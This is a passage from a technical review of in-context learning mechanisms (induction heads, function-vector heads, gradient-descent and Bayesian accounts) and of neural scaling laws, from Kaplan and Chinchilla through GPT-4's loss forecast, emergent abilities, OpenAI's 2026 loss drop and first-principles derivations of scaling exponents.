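Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1. The vector at "runs" can now include information about "fox", so an induction head needs only one layer. If induction heads drive in-context learning, one-layer networks should now go through the sudden change, and two-layer networks might do so earlier. Both happened. This was a risky prediction in Popper's sense, because there would have been no reason to expect it if induction heads and in-context learning merely shared a cause unrelated to matching. The discovery of induction heads in large models counts for less as a prediction, since Elhage and colleagues had already announced it when they published the two-layer analysis.

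The causal evidence comes only from small networks, because Olsson and colleagues did not try removing induction heads from the full-scale models. When they removed the heads from small attention-only networks, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. Removal also reduced it in small networks with feedforward parts, but the heads interact with those parts, which makes each head's share harder to judge. For each large model, the team had only about 15 saved versions from the whole of training, so two changes that fell between the same pair of versions might have happened some way apart. The networks may have been learning to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as just one result.

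In the largest model, for example, one head that copied random tokens also attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another handled lines such as "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a color or a month with a fruit or an animal. About 65 percent of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type. These heads show that a large model can use the looser rule, but not how much in-context learning depends on it.

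One result fitted the proposal less well. After the sudden change, the gap in loss was about 0.4 for both tiny networks and the 13-billion-parameter model. Larger models are usually much better at learning tasks from examples, so the gap probably didn't capture part of that ability.

### Removing each kind of head separately

Two other groups had meanwhile found a different kind of head, whose outputs add up to a vector that represents a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding this vector, called a function vector, to the network's activations makes the network do the task without any examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

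To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples were useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The top 2 percent of heads on this test did not overlap with the top 2 percent of induction heads in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. But heads that scored high as one type tended to score fairly high as the other, so removing many induction heads also removes some that carry function vectors.

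To deal with this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured few-shot accuracy (the share of correct answers after ten examples) on 19 tasks. They also measured the gap in loss that Olsson and colleagues had used.

| Measure | Small models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot accuracy | At 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head matter about equally | Above 1 billion, removing induction heads does about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads does much more |
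| Gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens | Below 160 million, removing either kind has little more effect than removing random heads | Above 345 million, induction heads matter more, but their lead shrinks as models grow |

Part of the 2022 claim still holds. Induction heads appear in models from several developers, form early in training, and help predict later tokens in models with at least a few hundred million parameters. The claim that they are the main mechanism of in-context learning in large models fails if in-context learning means learning a task from examples. The claim is not refuted on Olsson and colleagues' measure, but the shrinking lead counts against extending it to much larger models.

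Induction heads may still matter for how function-vector heads develop. In Pythia, a family of open models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They suggest that the simpler mechanism helps a network learn the more complex one. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

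Other experiments had seemed to favor induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova removed a small share of them from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32 percent, to near chance, and most of the benefit of the examples disappeared on language tasks. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that perform both functions. This explanation fits their data, but they did not test these two models. Literal matching should also help most on abstract patterns.

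Newer work supports the distinction but suggests that how much a model relies on each kind of head depends on its architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one that gains layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did, but the other two models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary transformer did.

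Feedforward parts, which Elhage and colleagues had left out, matter even for copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports strong induction heads in all eight of the small open models it covers. In the smallest model, removing the best induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feedforward part of the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Yang, Cho and Inoue point out in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* that removal experiments measure how much a component matters but not how it works.

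The two-step mechanism is not universal either. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second mechanism for the same behavior, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the next position. The two-layer network therefore predicted the behavior of heads in other models better than it predicted their mechanisms.

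### In-context learning as gradient descent

Another group of theorists began with a learning algorithm and asked whether attention could run it. In their setup, each prompt contains pairs of inputs x_i and answers y_i that follow a hidden linear rule y = Wx, then a new input x. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples.

Starting from the guess W = 0, one step of gradient descent of size η on the squared error over N examples gives

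W = (η / N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ

and the prediction for the new input is

ŷ = Wx = (η / N) Σ y_i (x_i · x)

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, noticed that an attention head without softmax can compute exactly the prediction a linear model makes after one step of gradient descent from zero weights. The head multiplies each example's answer by x_i · x and adds up the results. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input is 3. The multipliers are 3 and 6, so the sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. With step size η = 0.4 and two examples, the sum is scaled by 0.4 / 2 = 0.2. The prediction is 6, which is correct because each answer is twice its input. With other examples, the same step size would usually give a somewhat wrong prediction.

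This shows that attention can perform a step of gradient descent, not that training leads to it. So the researchers trained a single layer of this simplified attention on random regression problems. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the derived weights. On inputs larger than any in training, the layer and the algorithm became less accurate together. This is good evidence that the layer had learned the algorithm, because two different methods could easily agree on familiar problems and diverge on unfamiliar ones. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) later proved that such a layer, with the best possible weights, performs one gradient step with the step size adjusted for different directions.

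Deeper networks did better than the theory predicted. Von Oswald and colleagues matched a two-layer network by adding a transformation of the inputs with one fitted constant, and a five-layer network with 10 additional constants. Fitting constants this way is closer to Tom's method than to Ruth's. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found that small networks behaved like gradient descent and larger ones like least squares, which computes the best-fitting rule directly.

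The account is also linked to induction heads. When inputs and answers were separate tokens, von Oswald and colleagues found that a two-layer network first learned to copy information between neighboring tokens, and only then matched one step of gradient descent. The copying resembles the first half of what an induction head does, and they could not get it to work without softmax in the layer that did the copying.

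Von Oswald and colleagues thought that language models might learn from prompts in a similar way, though they expected their results to explain only part of the process. This would matter for AI safety because researchers had worried about mesa-optimizers, which are trained networks that run their own optimization procedure. Olsson and colleagues had seen no evidence of mesa-optimizers in their language models.

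Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested the idea on LLaMA-7B. They noted that the regression networks had trained only on prompts full of examples, whereas language models train on ordinary text. They also calculated that more than 99.99 percent of the entries in some of the derived weight matrices would be zero, which is far from true of LLaMA. This second argument seems weak because rotating the residual stream would fill in the zeros without changing what the network computes.

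Shen and colleagues' behavioral tests are more convincing. Gradient descent on a batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA's probabilities changed when they reordered eight examples in a prompt about classifying news articles. The change was larger than under two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples it had seen in prompts. The ten most probable tokens after fine-tuning matched those from prompting less closely than the tokens from two differently ordered prompts matched each other. Fine-tuning also needed far more data, reaching 42 percent accuracy on the news task with 8 examples and 69 percent with 512.

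These results count heavily against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning. They do not rule out gradient descent on some small internal model, because Shen and colleagues could test only a few guesses about which weights it would involve. But a version of the theory that does not specify the internal model makes few testable predictions. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) moves the account closer to real transformers by keeping softmax, and proposes that they may learn to classify through a form of gradient descent based on similarity between inputs. It is still difficult to extend this account to models trained on ordinary text.

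### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, started from the training data instead. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a network that predicts its later tokens well must infer what kind of document it is reading. A prompt full of examples calls for the same inference. If c stands for the hidden task or type of document,

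p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(answer | c, prompt) · p(c | prompt)

Suppose that translation into French has a probability of 1 percent before the prompt begins, and that each example is 20 times as probable under translation as under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, the probability of translation is 17 percent after one example, 80 percent after two and 99 percent after three. On this account, a few examples can be enough because the network can already translate and only has to infer from the prompt that translation is the task.

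The arithmetic also limits how much a predictor loses by not being told the task. Suppose there are N equally likely tasks. A Bayesian predictor gives any text at least 1/N of the probability that a predictor told the right task would give it, so its total loss is at most log N higher. Over τ tokens, that averages at most log(N)/τ per token, or 0.07 for 1,000 tasks and 100 tokens. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a bound of this form from later work that drops the original theory's restrictive assumptions.

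Xie and colleagues tested their account on a small artificial language in which they controlled the hidden concepts. Networks trained on it learned from examples in the prompt, and larger networks learned better even when their training loss was the same as that of smaller ones. The order of the examples mattered, and sometimes a prompt with no examples worked better than one with several. Researchers had already seen these effects in large models, so the experiment mostly reproduced known facts rather than predicting new ones. LSTMs, an older type of network without the transformer's attention heads, also learned from the prompt, so in-context learning can arise without induction heads.

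The Bayesian account therefore need not conflict with the other two. It describes what a good predictor should conclude from a prompt, and attention heads could be how a transformer reaches that conclusion. On linear regression the accounts partly agree, since the least-squares behavior that Akyürek and colleagues found in larger networks is also what ideal Bayesian inference would produce. The weakness of the Bayesian account is that it depends on assumptions about which tasks are possible and how common each one is. Researchers know these things for an artificial language, but nobody knows them for the text of the web, and a theorist who chooses the assumptions after seeing the results can make the account fit almost any result.

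Recent theorists have also applied the approach to training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) addresses why networks come to use the strategies they do, and *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) offers a Bayesian theory of how copying heads emerge. Yang and colleagues divide in-context learning into recognizing the task, which includes working out the possible labels, and learning how to do it. Bayesian inference over familiar tasks is best suited to explaining recognition. Theorists need an account of learning to explain how a model follows a rule that appeared nowhere in its training data. The gradient descent account was meant to provide one.

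## Forecasting the loss of large models from small ones

The theories of in-context learning describe mechanisms but make few numerical predictions that an experiment on a large model could contradict. Scaling laws don't describe attention heads or the structure of language, but researchers have used them to forecast the loss of large models closely, in one case from runs that used a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

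Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI fitted such laws to the loss of transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Each tenfold increase in compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training) lowered the loss by about 11 percent. Later that year OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the loss stayed close to the earlier curve over another hundredfold increase in compute.

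The curve could not continue forever, because it heads toward a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas for data and for compute would contradict each other at very roughly a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, so at least one of the formulas had to fail before that point.

### A floor and two penalties

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that has a floor:

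L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite network and finite data. The team used more than 400 training runs to estimate E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

For a network with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, N^a is about 4,870 and D^b is about 2,520. The penalties are therefore 406.4 / 4,870 = 0.083 and 410.7 / 2,520 = 0.163, and the predicted loss is 1.94. DeepMind trained this network and named it Chinchilla. Its predecessor, Gopher, used slightly less compute, with four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much text.

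| Network | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

By this formula, Gopher was too big for the amount of text it had read.

### The dispute over size and data

Developers followed the earlier law when choosing Gopher's size and amount of training text. According to Kaplan and colleagues' fit, if compute grows a hundredfold, the network should be 29 times as large and trained on only 3.5 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about tenfold. Hoffmann's team predicted that a network a quarter of Gopher's size would do better with the same compute, and trained Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests, including a broad exam called MMLU, where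 it scored 67.5 percent against Gopher's 60.

Both teams' curves fitted their own runs well, so the disagreement came from how they had trained the networks and counted their size and compute. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, the size of the steps in gradient descent. Training programs usually shrink it toward the end of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than necessary. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected its procedure. They counted the compute in the network's last layer, shortened a warm-up phase that was too long for small networks, and tuned the training settings separately for each size. These changes moved the recommendation to Hoffmann and colleagues' value without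 any special care over the learning-rate schedule. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues' decision to leave the vocabulary's stored vectors out of the parameter count. Those vectors make up a much larger share of small networks than of big ones, so omitting them skewed the results from small networks and changed the advice for networks thousands of times larger.

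The Chinchilla fit was also flawed. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. Error margins as narrow as the original ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The DeepMind team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

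The new constants change Chinchilla's predicted loss only slightly, from 1.94 to 1.97, but they have a larger effect on the estimated best use of compute. With the original constants, the best model for Chinchilla's compute budget has 30 to 40 billion parameters, depending on how one rounds the exponents, and is trained on well over 2 trillion tokens. With the new ones, it has 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, which is close to what DeepMind built and in line with two other methods in the original paper. The floor also moved by 0.13, almost as much as the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the new floor. A formula can therefore predict loss accurately within the measured range and somewhat beyond it even when its individual constants are quite wrong, which is a reason for caution about any theory meant to explain the exponents.

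### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

The clearest prediction in advance came from OpenAI. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained a series of small models by the same method it planned to use for GPT-4, none with more than a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted

loss = floor + k / C^m

where C is compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, the team used the curve to forecast the final loss on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data. The forecast was very accurate.

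By the standards set out for Ruth and Tom, the GPT-4 forecast was a strong result. The formula had only three constants, and small runs had fixed all of them. A simpler extrapolation could easily have missed, as the refitted Chinchilla constants illustrate. With the best split between size and data, they give a loss of 2.63 at a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, 2.17 at a hundredth, and 1.97 at the full amount. A power law without a floor, drawn through the first two points, gives 1.80 at full compute. However, OpenAI announced the GPT-4 forecast together with the result and kept the amount of compute secret, so outsiders have to trust its account of the order of events.

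OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. For each group, it averaged the logarithm of the pass rate and extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in the report's chart, and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The method also needed problems that every small model could solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

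Other abilities did not follow the trend seen in smaller models. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, scores had fallen as models got larger. A researcher extending that curve would have expected GPT-4 to fail, but its score was nearly perfect.

### Why abilities are harder to forecast

Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so a sudden gain on a few of them barely moves it. Tests of ability usually mark a whole answer right or wrong. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability.

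| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 97% | 0.03 | 74% |

The loss improves substantially in the first step, but the test score stays near zero. Then the score shoots up.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many such leaps. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On an arithmetic test that included three-digit addition, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters.

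Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the leaps came from the way the tasks were scored. In the BIG-bench collection of tasks, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two measures, one for multiple choice and one requiring an exact match. When the researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its scores improved smoothly. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing strict scoring methods.

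In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Jason Wei answered that people who ask for a sum want the exact sum, so the score that gives no credit for near misses is the one that matters. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that on some tasks, networks of different sizes stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below roughly the same value, even under smoother scores. The sudden formation of induction heads is also hard to attribute to scoring, since it left a bump in the loss itself.

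Schaeffer and colleagues seem right that a smooth quantity often lies beneath a sudden leap. OpenAI's coding forecast depended on one, because taking logarithms turns a product of many chances into a sum. But finding a smooth quantity afterwards is easier than using it to forecast. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the right answer can rise steadily while the probability of one tempting wrong answer rises faster, so the score doesn't improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models on a task to make the leap appear at a smaller scale, and could sometimes forecast when larger models would make it. They could forecast for models trained with up to about four times as much compute, compared with 10,000 times for GPT-4's loss.

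### The drop in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use loss (also called log-perplexity) as a shared measure of progress. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, which means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from about 37 to 40 to 47 percent.

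Most of that gain came late. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) puts the break between them in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it. At the earlier rate, loss would have taken almost seven years to fall from 0.91 to 0.76. The sevenfold difference between the two rates depends on the choice of lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's later range as four to ten.

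A scaling law normally predicts a slowdown. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining loss above the floor, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Something other than steady growth along one curve must have happened.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research arriving together. gw suggests that the company may have solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of improvements, and then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. gw offers this as the default explanation, without claiming to know that it is true.

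Other evidence fits this explanation. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that pretraining grew little after GPT-4, apart from GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much and which OpenAI soon retired. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although they came out almost three years apart. Anthropic published its own curve in December, and METR also found a speed-up there, but a less distinct one. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog at OpenAI would produce that difference, but it would not explain Anthropic's smaller speed-up.

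A more consequential possibility is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. This forecast does not show that AI caused the break in February 2026. The next year or two of data should help to separate the explanations. The loss should fall more slowly once a backlog runs out, but it should keep falling steeply if research keeps getting faster.

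The choice of test text also matters. OpenAI measured loss on code, so it could have lowered that loss by training on more or better code, without improving the model as much elsewhere. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code in the training data as an example of the unglamorous decisions that may produce future gains.

Some of the pattern may also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz is concerned that the chart does not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10 percent fewer tokens, and the model gives the whole text the same probability as before, the loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. Without a correction, the chart could hide real progress in 2024 and make the early years look too flat. The tokenizer change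 alone could not explain a steep fall among later models that share a tokenizer. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspects an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen code to test on.

The backlog seems to be the best explanation for the sharp corner in OpenAI's curve. AI may also have contributed to the research, but outsiders cannot estimate how much from 13 points.

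### A law for one recipe, a trend across many

The constants in a scaling law belong to one recipe, which includes the training text, tokenizer, architecture and training method. The forecast of GPT-4 worked with a recipe that OpenAI had kept the same since the small runs. The 2026 chart does not meet this condition, because OpenAI changed its recipe many times between GPT-3.5 and the models of 2026.

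The chart also has dates on its horizontal axis, where a scaling law would have compute, and Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against compute. Without that plot, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop in loss came from moving down one curve with bigger models and how much came from shifting to a lower curve with a better recipe. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, far below outside estimates. That suggests much of the improvement at Anthropic came from better recipes.

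Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains from better training text and better model designs. They trained small networks using combinations of public texts and designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or nearly a doubling each year. Because the training text varied, Patel and Han could not compare the networks by loss, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. Their largest runs used about 10^19 operations, several million times fewer than a frontier model, and the gains could be quite different at frontier scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds estimates of the yearly gain ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

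A trend line through changing recipes is therefore a much weaker basis for a forecast than a scaling law. The trend depends on what researchers discover and how much companies choose to spend, and it can change direction while every scaling law still holds. Anyone who had extended OpenAI's line from 2022 through 2025 would have missed the fall in 2026, and anyone extending the steep line now could miss the next change.

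### Equal loss, unequal ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what a finished model can do. Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-law work of 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point with OpenAI's own models. He compared their loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Faisal reports the figures:

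| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. Lorica notes that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss describes the base model, before reinforcement learning begins. He still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below both o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

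The two measures sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the capability index accelerated in 2024, at about the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, apparently driven by reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was almost flat in those years. When it began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's showed a matching change in trend. Techkoll describes METR's tentative explanation that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they gained from lower loss and from better use of output tokens.

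This matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree not to go below certain loss values until they can better understand and monitor their models. He argues that lower loss has reliably come with new abilities, and says that solutions to open mathematics problems began arriving one after another once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. But nobody had predicted that this would happen at that value. Cornelißen reports that Pachocki expects losses between 0.68 and 0.70 to bring further abilities that will change the field. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities these will be, so his expectation would be hard to contradict.

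Kaplan objects that a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also objects that it could push developers toward smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. According to Faisal, Kaplan would instead combine a capability index, measured after all training, with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

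## Deriving the scaling exponents from first principles

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss with a curve fitted to smaller training runs, and a new training recipe would have needed a new curve. Theorists would like to calculate the curve's exponent without fitting it, for example from the statistics of the text or the geometry of the network. A successful theory would explain why loss follows a power law and might show how to make it fall faster. Halving the loss above its floor takes about 1,000 times as much data if the exponent is 0.1, but about 10 times as much if it is 0.3.

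### How far back the useful tokens go

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the data exponent from two measurable properties of language. The theory applies when the network is large enough, and trained well enough, that only the amount of text limits its loss.

One property is how quickly the relationship between tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens, the researchers compared how often the second appears n positions after the first with how often it would by chance. They put the differences in a table and computed its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the table. This value falls roughly as n^(−β).

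A training set is only a sample, and in a sample of P tokens, chance alone creates apparent correlations of about 1/√P. Leaving out constants, a real correlation at distance n is therefore detectable only if

n^(−β) > P^(−1/2), which means n < P^(1/(2β))

This limit is the horizon. According to the theory, tokens beyond it don't help the network, because the training set is too small for the network to learn how they matter.

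The other property is how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Let H_n be the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees only the previous n tokens. It falls toward a floor H_∞ as n grows, and Cagnetta and colleagues assumed that the gap shrinks as n^(−γ). If a network makes good use of everything within the horizon and nothing beyond it, its loss is the value of H_n at the horizon, so

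loss − H_∞ ∝ [P^(1/(2β))]^(−γ) = P^(−γ/(2β))

With β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, for example, ten times as much text makes the horizon 3.7 times as long and removes 35 percent of the loss above the floor.

The formula fails if a network is slow to learn to use nearby tokens, because errors within the horizon then dominate the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this in shallow networks. They checked a deeper network on contexts of up to 12 tokens, using training sets at least ten times as large as the theory requires for those contexts. The remaining avoidable loss fell faster than the formula's rate, as the theory requires.

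### Predicted and observed exponents

The team measured both properties in TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and in WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained separate networks on different amounts of each.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β (fading of correlations) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ (value of longer context) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
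| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, five smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, all training sets in the fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The formula has no constants fitted to the loss curves, and it correctly predicts a smaller exponent for WikiText than for TinyStories. Using one dataset's exponent for the other would have been wrong. The match for TinyStories gets worse as the fit includes larger training sets, and when it includes all 12, most of the observed range lies below the prediction.

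The theory also predicts how the loss curves for different context lengths are related. The amount of text needed for a context of n tokens to become useful should grow as n^(2β), and the loss should fall as n^(−γ). In TinyStories, the loss with 16 tokens of context should be 64 percent of the loss with 4, provided that the 16-token network trained on 11.5 times as much text. Rescaling both axes by these factors should make all the curves collapse onto one. They nearly did for both collections, and the match became visibly worse when the team moved β outside its margin of error. This is a harder test than predicting the single exponent, because many curves have to line up.

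A LLaMA-style network trained on TinyStories was an exception, with curves that lined up best for β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, but the network's overall loss was compatible with an exponent of 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The derivation also depends partly on trained language models. Almost every long context is unique, so nobody can find H_n by counting. The researchers instead estimated it from the losses of the networks they had trained on the most text. This isn't circular, because γ measures how loss changes with context length at a fixed amount of text, while the predicted exponent measures how loss changes with the amount of text. Networks of several designs also gave similar values of γ, which suggests that it is a property of the text. But someone has to train a good network before using the formula, so it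 can't yet replace a fit to small runs. For WikiText, the central estimate of γ uses only three points.

The observed exponents in the table are also hard to compare with Chinchilla's data exponent, because they come from straight-line fits on logarithmic axes with no floor, while Chinchilla's fit includes one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving out the floor can make a fitted exponent too small by a factor of about two.

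The GPT-2-style networks had about 98 million to 600 million parameters, and the horizon never exceeded a few tens of tokens. Current models accept contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) compares a related theory with the losses on web text of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The fits are mostly excellent, but for the Qwen and Llama models the loss at first falls faster than a power law, and at the longest contexts it is still falling where the theory predicts that it levels off. A single γ may not describe the whole range.

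### Overlapping features and the width of a network

Cagnetta and colleagues' formula leaves out network size. Liu, Liu and Gore studied size in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). They used the toy model of superposition, in which a network stores more features than its vectors have entries. The number of entries, m, is the network's width.

The squares of a unit vector's components along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. The squared overlap between two directions chosen at random therefore also averages 1/m. Overlaps between features create false scores, whose squared error is proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width m halves this error. Transformers train on a different loss, but for small overlaps that loss is also roughly proportional to the squared overlap.

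On this account, the scaling hardly depends on how common each feature is. Liu and colleagues tried three very different frequency distributions, and the toy network's loss fell roughly as 1/m in all of them. When they changed the training to discourage overlap, the network kept only the most common features, and its loss depended on how common the ones it left out were. The 1/m rule also failed when a few features were much more common than the rest, but token frequencies in real text are not that uneven.

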